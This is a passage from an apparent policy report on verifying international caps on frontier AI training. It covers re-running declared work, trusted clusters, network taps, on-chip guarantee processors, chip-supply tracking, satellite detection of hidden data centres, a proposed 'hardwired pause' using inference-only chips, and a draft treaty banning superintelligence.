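Small differences are normal, because chips round numbers and order their calculations slightly differently each time. The tolerance ε allows for this. If it is too small, honest companies fail the test, and if it is too large, a false transcript may pass.

The same approach works for inference. Inspectors take a customer's question, run it through the declared model, and check whether the answer matches the record. If a fraction f of the work segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

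1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of segments that are false | 100 re-run | 300 re-run | 3,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

At the example facility, a run of 10^25 FLOP disguised as customer work would make about a third of the quarter's records false. Inspectors who re-ran eight segments would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. A disguised run of 10^24 FLOP would make 3.3 per cent of the records false, and inspectors would need to re-run 91 segments for a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If each segment represents 100 chip-hours, re-running them would take 9,100 chip-hours, or 0.04 per cent of the facility's work. A hundred chips could do this in four days.

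The company gains little by working slowly. If it spreads the smaller run over a year, only 0.8 per cent of each quarter's records are false, and 91 re-runs give about an even chance of finding one. Over four quarters, though, the chance of finding at least one is again 95 per cent.

These figures hold only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If a forgery passes nine times out of ten, the chance of catching the smaller run in a quarter falls to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need about 920 re-runs to bring it back to 95 per cent. If the forgery always passes, no number of re-runs will help. Researchers have already shown how to fool the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's version must resist a stronger opponent, because a state that knows the true history of a run might spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. He sees one advantage for inspectors: they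 can keep some of their tests secret, so a forger never knows which ones a transcript must pass.

The re-runs also need a place where the company's secrets are safe. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues explain how the two sides could share control of it. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the chips, so that the company could not rig the test. The company would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people as they leave, and check that only the agreed amount of information gets out.

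Ideally, inspectors would use chips from their own suppliers, but American and Chinese chips do not run the same programs in exactly the same way. Inspectors could have the company convert its programs to run on their chips, or they could imitate the company's chips in software. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitation would take about 10,000 times as much computing as running the programs normally, so it would be practical only for tiny checks.

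### When the records disagree

A mismatch can be a sign of cheating, but it can also come from a stray cosmic ray that flipped a bit or a mistake in the inspectors' software, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a complete inspection system. Under the draft's design, automated checks would cover millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed its check, inspectors checking five million a day would face five false alarms daily. They could not treat every mismatch as a violation, but if they dismissed them all, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault.

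The parties therefore need to measure the rate of honest failures before the treaty takes effect and agree on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the machines involved, then demand more intrusive measurements. If doubts remained, they could ask for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a limited penalty. At the example facility, the explanation might be the full record of one disputed job, which the company would open inside the trusted cluster.

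It may also be hard to tell who is to blame for a violation. A cloud company's customer might break the rules using rented chips, or a government might secretly order its own companies to break them. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations. Both are well placed to notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it would suggest that they were involved.

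Staff can supply evidence that does not depend on machines. Whistleblower programmes could offer rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors, who could also interview employees separately to check whether their accounts agree. If 200 people know about a forbidden run, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one reveals it is 87 per cent. If a state needs only 20 people for the run, the chance falls to 18 per cent, or lower if the state picks them for their loyalty. Intelligence agencies can look for forbidden runs without anyone's permission, but a government may be unable to share the evidence without exposing its sources.

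If other methods cannot establish what a declared data centre is doing, inspectors can switch off its chips and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last resort. It would be effective, but it would also stop all permitted work, so companies have good reason to help develop more precise methods.

### Building the checks into the chips

The chips themselves could provide much of the evidence. Baker and colleagues start from two existing security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could include a program that keeps records. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's, and both can trust the result. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. A limited version of such certificates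 has already been built and published. Certificates would give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, which they can only infer from outside measurements.

Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the frontier developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot showed that an evaluator and a developer can work together this way, but it did not test whether the technology would withstand a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

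The main doubt about on-chip checks is whether the hardware can be made secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to prefer speed to security. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

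In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie and colleagues propose placing a separate, small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it connects to, with a tamper-proof enclosure around both. The processor could monitor everything entering and leaving the chip, sign statements about what the chip had done and, if the parties wished, block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys needed to sign those statements, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure as separate components, partly so that different parties could design and make them.

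Under such a system, a chip could stop a run at the cap, before any violation occurred. Ammann, who helped develop the idea, and Hastings-Woodhouse consider this essential in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late. The power to block work could also let whoever controls the rules switch off a rival's computers, so Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would require several parties to approve any change to the rules. Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement in which inspectors can see every permission a chip receives but cannot refuse one.

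In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the devices in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described the devices as "conceptual".

### Adding monitors to existing data centres

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check a data centre without relying on its AI chips. Simple taps that nobody can reprogram would record the facility's network traffic and send inspectors only signed hashes of it. The company would keep the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly. Later, inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random, and the company would have to enter the matching data into an isolated computer inside the facility. That computer would release only an answer in an agreed form, such as "training"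 or "inference".

In this design, several taps from different suppliers would record the same traffic and inspectors would compare their hashes, so the two sides would not need a chip that they both trust. To cheat, a company would have to defeat all the taps at once and make them produce false hashes that stood up to later checks. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the wiring.

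According to the draft, governments and companies are likely to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. The system is meant to use parts already on the market, so that it can be installed in weeks or months instead of the years needed for new chips. These costs and installation times are design goals and have not been measured.

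A related proposal in *Verification for International AI Governance* combines special-purpose monitors in each data centre with one data centre that all parties have checked and can run private computations. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes work on tools to check more specific claims, such as that a company is using only a model that has passed certain tests. One supporting tool would prove that a chip's memory is empty. Inspectors could fill the memory with random data and ask for it back, which would leave no room for a hidden model.

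### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. One way to apply these labels is to use "oversight" for methods that depend on people with access, "proof" for evidence that can be recomputed, and "infrastructure" for equipment that monitors or controls the chips.

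| Method | Type | What it can show | Whom inspectors must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Oversight | Which chips are present, and whether they are off | Their own staff | Ready if they get access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Oversight | Any violation that staff know about | Employees willing to talk | Ready, but effect uncertain |
| Weight snapshots | Proof | Which training run produced the weights on a chip | Chipmaker and trusted cluster | False transcripts unsolved |
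| Re-running samples | Proof | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Trusted cluster | False records unsolved |
| Power sensors | Infrastructure | Roughly how much computing took place | Makers of the sensors | Simple devices, incomplete analysis |
| Network taps | Infrastructure | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Makers of the taps and guards | Partial versions soonest |
| Signed certificates from chips | Infrastructure | Which code and data a chip used | Chip designer and manufacturer | Features exist, security doubtful |
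| Guarantee processor | Infrastructure | Whether a chip obeyed the rules | Makers of processor and enclosure | Conceptual in June 2025 |

Verifying the claim about the example facility takes more than one type of check. Inspectors can count the chips but cannot see what they calculate. Re-running recorded work can show that a record is false but will not find work that the company left out. Power sensors can show that something is missing from the records but cannot identify it. A first system could use all three: inspectors to count the chips and guard the wiring, power sensors to measure how much computing took place, and re-runs to test the records.

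Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. This is a weakness in the other five, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at servers whether they are training a model or handling a large number of customer requests.

Combining methods may also help less than it appears to, because several layers could fail together. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, and their failures were independent, a violation would escape all six only 0.07 per cent of the time. But loyal conspirators could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence together, and a compromised trusted cluster could spoil the analysis of both taps and sensors. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, a violation would escape 2.7 per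 cent of the time. Those odds might still deter a state that feared being caught more than it valued a secret model.

Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until engineers make substantial progress.

### What an inspection gives away

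Even a method that works may reveal too much. Mark Daley's War on the Rocks article on AI verification begins with this problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If it exposes too much, the inspected state is safer without an agreement. For some weapons, no level of access gives one side enough assurance while keeping the other side safe.

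Vaynman and Tristan Volpe help explain why the conflict is worse for some technologies. They look at how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and at how closely the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has no civilian use, so a satellite can find it without seeing anything else of value. The fermenters that caused problems for the Biological Weapons Convention are part of ordinary industry, and their forbidden uses are hard to tell from permitted ones, so inspectors cannot check one without getting close to a factory's commercial secrets.

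Daley places data centres between missile fields and fermenters. A large data centre is about as easy to see as a missile field, since it fills big buildings and uses a lot of power and cooling, but the work inside it is as hard to identify as the contents of a fermenter. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas a finished computation leaves no physical trace on the chip. Like fermenters, data centres are also integrated with industry, so civilian and military work may share a cluster.

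Inspectors could therefore learn a lot from the measurements described above. Power readings taken every second would show when a training run started, how often it crashed and how quickly engineers restarted it. Network traffic could reveal how the company divides a model among its chips. Daley thinks chip counts and usage data would also show a rival how quickly the state could mobilise its computers in a crisis, and which facilities support its armed forces.

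He proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The system must separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore whatever they don't need are not enough. He thinks nobody has yet proven that this requirement can be met in a data centre when the other side is a state.

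The methods differ greatly in how much they reveal beyond whether a data centre is complying. Interviews are hard to filter, because an engineer may give away a secret while answering a permitted question. Power sensors reveal less if they report one total a day instead of a reading every second, but short hidden jobs then become harder to find. Hashes and trusted clusters reveal the least, since inspectors might receive only "pass" or "fail". New START inspectors had a similar arrangement when they counted warheads under covers, though what they were checking did not change during the inspection.

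Cryptography may eventually do better. Lawfare describes techniques that let one government run agreed code on its private data and show a rival only the result and evidence that the code and data were the right ones. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing why, could do this without a trusted cluster, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say these proofs still take too much computation for most uses in AI.

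Daley warns that the timing of even a series of "pass" results may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine the results with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. Better AI makes it easier both to draw such inferences and to detect forbidden runs. A state has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored data using the AI available five years later. If it responds by releasing less data, opponents of the treaty in the other country can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

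Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready yet, but it also exposes the most secrets. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that governments develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. It also recommends that they set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The example facility could begin with chip counts, power totals and a few re-runs in a trusted cluster, which would let both sides learn how often honest records fail the checks before a false alarm could bring down a treaty.

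## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

The checks on declared data centres would not expose a training run in a building that inspectors do not know about. To rule out such a run, inspectors must account for the chips. They can at least count chips, because only a few companies can make them and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that inspectors would have to follow every new chip into a monitored facility and, separately, find the chips that companies had bought before the agreement. Following new chips is considerably easier, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI.

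### From the chip factory to the data centre

Most stages in the production of an advanced AI chip depend on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit, and no other company can match its scale or the proportion of its packaged chips that work.

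ASML in turn depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. ASML's machines are also hard to move discreetly. They travel in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint by the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at the University of California, Berkeley.

Under an agreement, inspectors would record each chip at manufacture, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment to a buyer outside the agreement. They would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

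Inspectors could check one supplier's records against another's. An H100 has five working stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers report selling 10.5 million stacks for chips of this kind, while the packaging plants report 2 million finished chips, which need only 10 million stacks. The other 500,000 are enough for 100,000 more chips. Most might be in a warehouse or in faulty units, but inspectors would know to look for them. Nuclear inspectors balance a plant's uranium accounts in much the same way.

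Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to work with today's supply chain, because in the worst case governments could stop production at a handful of plants. Thieves might still take a few chips in transit, which matters more if a few chips are enough to break the rules. A secret chip factory is unrealistic for now because existing factories are so large and complex. Even if simpler factories became sufficient, they would probably be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

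The supply chain may become less concentrated. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese developers had begun to train some models on domestic chips. Fithian told the magazine Nautilus that China has probably come closest to making everything at home. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. A tracking system that covered only ASML, TSMC and the memory makers would therefore already miss some chips, and inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

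### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Epoch AI's data for the existing stock of chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors may know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips. The other 17 million are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. An agreement would start from owners' declarations, and inspectors would need to search only for what was missing from them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving roughly a million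 unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

A census of the 20.2 million chips would have to be extremely thorough. If it accounted for 99 per cent of them, 202,000 would still be missing. To get that number below 10,000, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95 per cent. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, so any one owner could do less than the total suggests, but a government could gather a large number of the chips.

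Fithian thinks a census is feasible because chips are expensive and leave records when companies make them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. An American business that spends $10 million on computers, enough for about 330 H100s at $30,000 each, would give up a large tax saving by not reporting them. This works well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but less well against a government that hides them from foreign inspectors, because that government controls the tax records. Inspectors would then depend on the sellers' records, which are less useful for smuggled chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* mentions reports that Chinese companies are acquiring restricted chips illicitly.

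Lawful chip exports to China before an agreement also make the later search harder, because inspectors have more chips to account for. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if sales of Nvidia's H200 chip were unrestricted.

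If the tracking of new chips works, though, the search for old ones only has to succeed once, because the owner of a hidden data centre could not add to the chips it had when the agreement took effect.

### What satellites can find

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is the best clue to what a building contains. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

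A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses cooling equipment similar to that of hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external features.

Joshua Clymer wrote a program that identifies data centres from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts and that detection gets much worse below that. Four missed sites are little evidence to base a treaty on, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis of open sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

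Electricity records can narrow the search if the host country's power companies cooperate, because data centres use a large and steady supply. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though this is probably too low. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Fifty teams that each inspected one site a week could visit 1,325 sites in about six months, but 30,000 would take them more than 11 years. These figures include only known data centres, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents.

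All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot entirely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. Informers may offer the best chance of finding such a site, and a larger site has more staff who might talk.

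### How long a hidden cluster would need

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on how quickly it can complete a forbidden training run. At about 40 per cent of top speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
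|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

The three totals are the lowest, middle and highest of the training caps compared earlier. With 10,000 chips, a state could exceed the lowest cap in less than three days. Inspectors who found the data centre a week later would be too late to prevent the run, and the state could already have copied the weights elsewhere. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have years to find the same data centre before the state exceeded it.

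The table assumes that the chips work together efficiently. However, developers can split a run between distant sites, though this slows the run somewhat. A state might therefore have 10,000 chips without any single site that draws 10 megawatts.

### The lower the cap, the harder the search

A lower cap restrains more AI development, but a state needs fewer chips to break it. At the speed assumed here, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a state willing to wait that long can reach 10^24 FLOP with 79 chips, 10^25 with 793 and 10^27 with about 79,000. Satellite images should reveal a site with 79,000 chips unless the state makes a serious effort to hide it. They have little chance of revealing a site with 793, and 79 would fit in a shipping container.

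By the same arithmetic, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is roughly the lowest cap that inspectors could enforce against a year-long secret run if they had only satellites and the state did not conceal the site. If concealment lets a state hide 100,000 chips, the lowest enforceable cap rises to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, higher than any of the proposed caps.

Two of the four proposals that set a cap, Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's, include none of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden facilities. The omission matters more for Al Ramiah's cap of 10^25 FLOP than for Aguirre's cap of 10^27, because breaking the lower cap takes only about a hundredth as many chips.

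A high cap would make a hidden data centre easier to find, but inspectors might have less time to find it. If states stop at 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability, a cheat has less distance to cover than if they had stopped at 60 per cent, and it has better AI to help. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that existing models help researchers develop their successors.

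The best argument for a low cap, despite the difficulty of enforcing it, is that a small violation would do limited harm. A secret run that just exceeds 10^24 FLOP produces a model no more powerful than many that companies had already trained by 2025. The serious danger comes from a cluster that continues training well past the cap. In a year, 10,000 hidden chips could perform 126 times the computation that the lowest cap allows. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on sites of that size and accept that they would miss some small ones, as long as better training methods did not soon make the small ones dangerous.

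### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". The researchers include Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday. Their plan would rely more on chip design than on a FLOP limit.

Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, including the Nvidia chips that fill today's large data centres. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips became available, owners of the old ones would phase them out. In Mint, the three Berkeley professors write that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient.

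Businesses and the public could keep using AI during the pause. Some chips capable of training models could also remain in "scientific preserves", where researchers would do declared, transparent work under international supervision. The preserves would need the same close monitoring as any other declared data centre allowed to train models.

Fithian argues that the plan is enforceable because a worrying violation would have to be large. He told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If those chips were no faster than H100s, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months. A cheat who wanted to get well beyond Astra with a run ten times as large would need about 417,000 such chips for a year, equal to more than a third of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. A site of that size would use around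 400 megawatts and would be very hard to miss in satellite images.

A violation on that scale would be much easier to detect than one involving 79 chips. The hardwired pause has this advantage because it allows models as capable as Astra and tries to stop only what comes after them. It would do little about the dangers of existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would have to concentrate on inference to address those. OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level of cyber danger, so the choice of which models the new chips may run would be as important as the ban on training.

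### The old chips during the changeover

Factories cannot replace 20 million chips at once. In the meantime, companies would use the old chips for inference, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used them for training. Fithian says that researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this, but that the tools will probably take time to become reliable. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is less encouraging, since its author knows of no prototype that meets the standards he considers necessary.

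Governments could begin with cruder measures, such as slowing the connections between groups of chips or switching some chips off. These would be expensive if demand for AI kept growing, because companies would lose computing power before the replacements arrived. Governments might then let the old chips run longer than planned.

The three professors concede that a pause might not last without a complete enough census of existing chips. Fithian talks of registering the "vast majority" of them. Whether that is enough depends on how many chips anyone breaking the pause has and how powerful each one is. If 202,000 chips were missing and one state held them all, it could complete a run ten times the size of Astra's in a little over two years, even without better methods.

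The state could not easily replace those chips as they broke down, since nobody would be making new ones. But under a FLOP cap without controls on chip production, the state could keep adding to its hidden cluster.

### Separating inference from training

A chip passes tokens forward through the model in both inference and training, but it works backwards only in training, to find how each weight contributed to the error. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict some operations that training needs. It could also block any model that lacks official approval.

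It is difficult to design a chip that can run models but not train them, because both tasks consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. If an inference-only chip lets its owner load any weights and run any program, programmers may find a way to train on it. Even if it trained models at one per cent of the normal speed, a million of them would equal 10,000 ordinary chips. Designers would have to make training extremely inefficient, and independent engineers would have to try to defeat the restriction before factories made the chips in large numbers.

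A stronger option is to build one approved model permanently into the chip. The Toronto start-up Taalas has done this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas's HC1 chip stores the weights in its transistors, where the owner cannot change them. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but no independent tests have confirmed this.

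Frontier models are much larger. At the HC1's density, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would take up 84 chips. Companies have also had little reason to buy hardware for one model when a better one may appear within months. Mint predicts that a pause would solve this second problem, because the approved models would stay current for years. It warns that a pause could also make their developers monopolists unless governments regulated them.

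Even the HC1 allows its model to be changed somewhat, because it has memory for adapters, small sets of additional weights that alter how a model behaves. A developer could train an adapter on other chips and then use it on thousands of HC1s. Designers could leave out that memory, but owners would then lose a way to correct the model if evaluators found a dangerous flaw, and might have to replace the chips.

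Because its weights are fixed, the HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so inspectors could not count such chips through memory makers and packaging plants. That would matter little if the chips really could not train models, but inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that the chips matched the approved design.

The inference hardware now on the market does not meet the plan's requirements. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of calculation. In the second, called decode, it produces one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In 2026 Nvidia, which had bought Groq's inference business for $20 billion, introduced a system that uses Nvidia's ordinary processors for prefill and specialised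 Groq chips for decode. AMD and Cerebras announced a similar combination in July. Both systems still contain processors that can train models, so a government that approved all "inference hardware" would also be approving hardware that can be used for training.

A chip that can only run models may still contribute to training elsewhere. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference used for training inside a laboratory. A state could use its permitted chips to generate training data for a hidden cluster, which would then need less computing power of its own.

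Longer reasoning and repeated attempts would also remain available during a pause. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that these sometimes take as much computation as a small training run, and developers could use them much more if factories made millions of efficient inference chips. People could therefore still accomplish more with the approved models while the plan stops new frontier models.

### Ten years of better training methods

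The claim that a pause could last ten years depends most on efficiency gains, because they would make each hidden chip more useful every year. The sum below starts from the 417,000 chips that would be needed today to complete, within a year, a run ten times as large as Astra's. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time before a hidden cluster could do the equivalent is:

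years = ln(417,000 ÷ hidden chips) ÷ ln(r)

| Yearly efficiency gain | 100,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.5 years | 9.2 years | 14.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 7 months | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

The run itself would take one more year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the lowest of the recent estimates discussed earlier, 10,000 hidden chips would become dangerous after about three and a half years. For the pause to hold for ten years against the same cluster, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of less than 1.45 a year. A pause, like a training cap, might slow progress somewhat, but nobody has observed one, so nobody knows whether it would slow progress enough.

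The approved models might speed up the search for better methods. Holliday points out that a model could not train its successor on inference-only chips, but it could still suggest a more efficient algorithm to someone with a hidden cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using classifiers to check everything that models read and write for forbidden research. Inspectors could do this only on chips they monitored. Because inference needs relatively few chips, they would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was doing the research in secret.

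Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives another reason why a pause might not stay equally secure throughout. In his model, computing power keeps growing while two countries hold their AI capability still, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. If computing power doubles every six months, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years in. Cooperation stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on his assumptions about what each country wants.

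Unlike a pause that limits only training runs, the hardwired pause would remove much of the growth that drives this result, because factories would stop making training-capable chips. Training methods would still become more efficient, and a threefold gain each year would strengthen a fixed set of hidden chips almost as fast as the fourfold annual growth in Gan's example. Governments could more safely agree to a three-year pause and extend it if a new census found few chips missing and training methods had improved slowly.

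## Banning superintelligence or limiting activities: what rival states could accept

A lasting pause in frontier AI, whether it relies on chip design or a training cap, needs the consent of at least the United States and China. Their governments could also agree to a treaty banning superintelligence itself, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. Such a ban is easy to explain to voters, but inspectors also need to know what to look for.

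### A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The strongest proposal for such a ban comes from Scher and colleagues, whose training cap of 10^24 FLOP is the lowest of those compared earlier. In the first article of their draft treaty, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, not to try, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The preamble and first article are modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which begins with the danger of nuclear war and then promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Members of the AI treaty could similarly keep using AI that is far from superintelligence. States that did not join would be denied chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

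The AI ban makes no exception like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's for the five nuclear powers, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The ban also has to work better than the treaty, which has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to four more states. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence anywhere as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building one.

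The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and other powerful states could join later. The council would approve inspections of suspicious sites, set the budget and appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term. The technical body would track chips, check how their owners used them and supervise the restrictions on research. Every new decision by the council would need consensus. Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

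Each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days. The chips would still belong to their owners, and owners of small clusters could use theirs remotely. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, so nobody could write off chips and secretly repair them.

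Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. The draft includes a procedure for settling disputes, to keep such action to a minimum.

### The rules that do the work

The draft treaty enforces its ban on superintelligence by limiting training and research and by controlling chips. It presumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and breaks the training limits is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not search for one. If a hospital group secretly trained a diagnostic model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would only have to show that the run exceeded the cap and had no exemption, even though nobody would think the model could overthrow humanity.

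The general prohibition is still useful because it covers cases the drafters did not foresee. Narrow rules leave gaps, as Germany's gas attack at Ypres showed. For example, a developer might find a new kind of AI that needs so little training computation that it stays below every threshold. Other states would have no grounds to object under a treaty made up only of FLOP limits, but the general prohibition would still forbid the project.

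### Defining a system by what it could do

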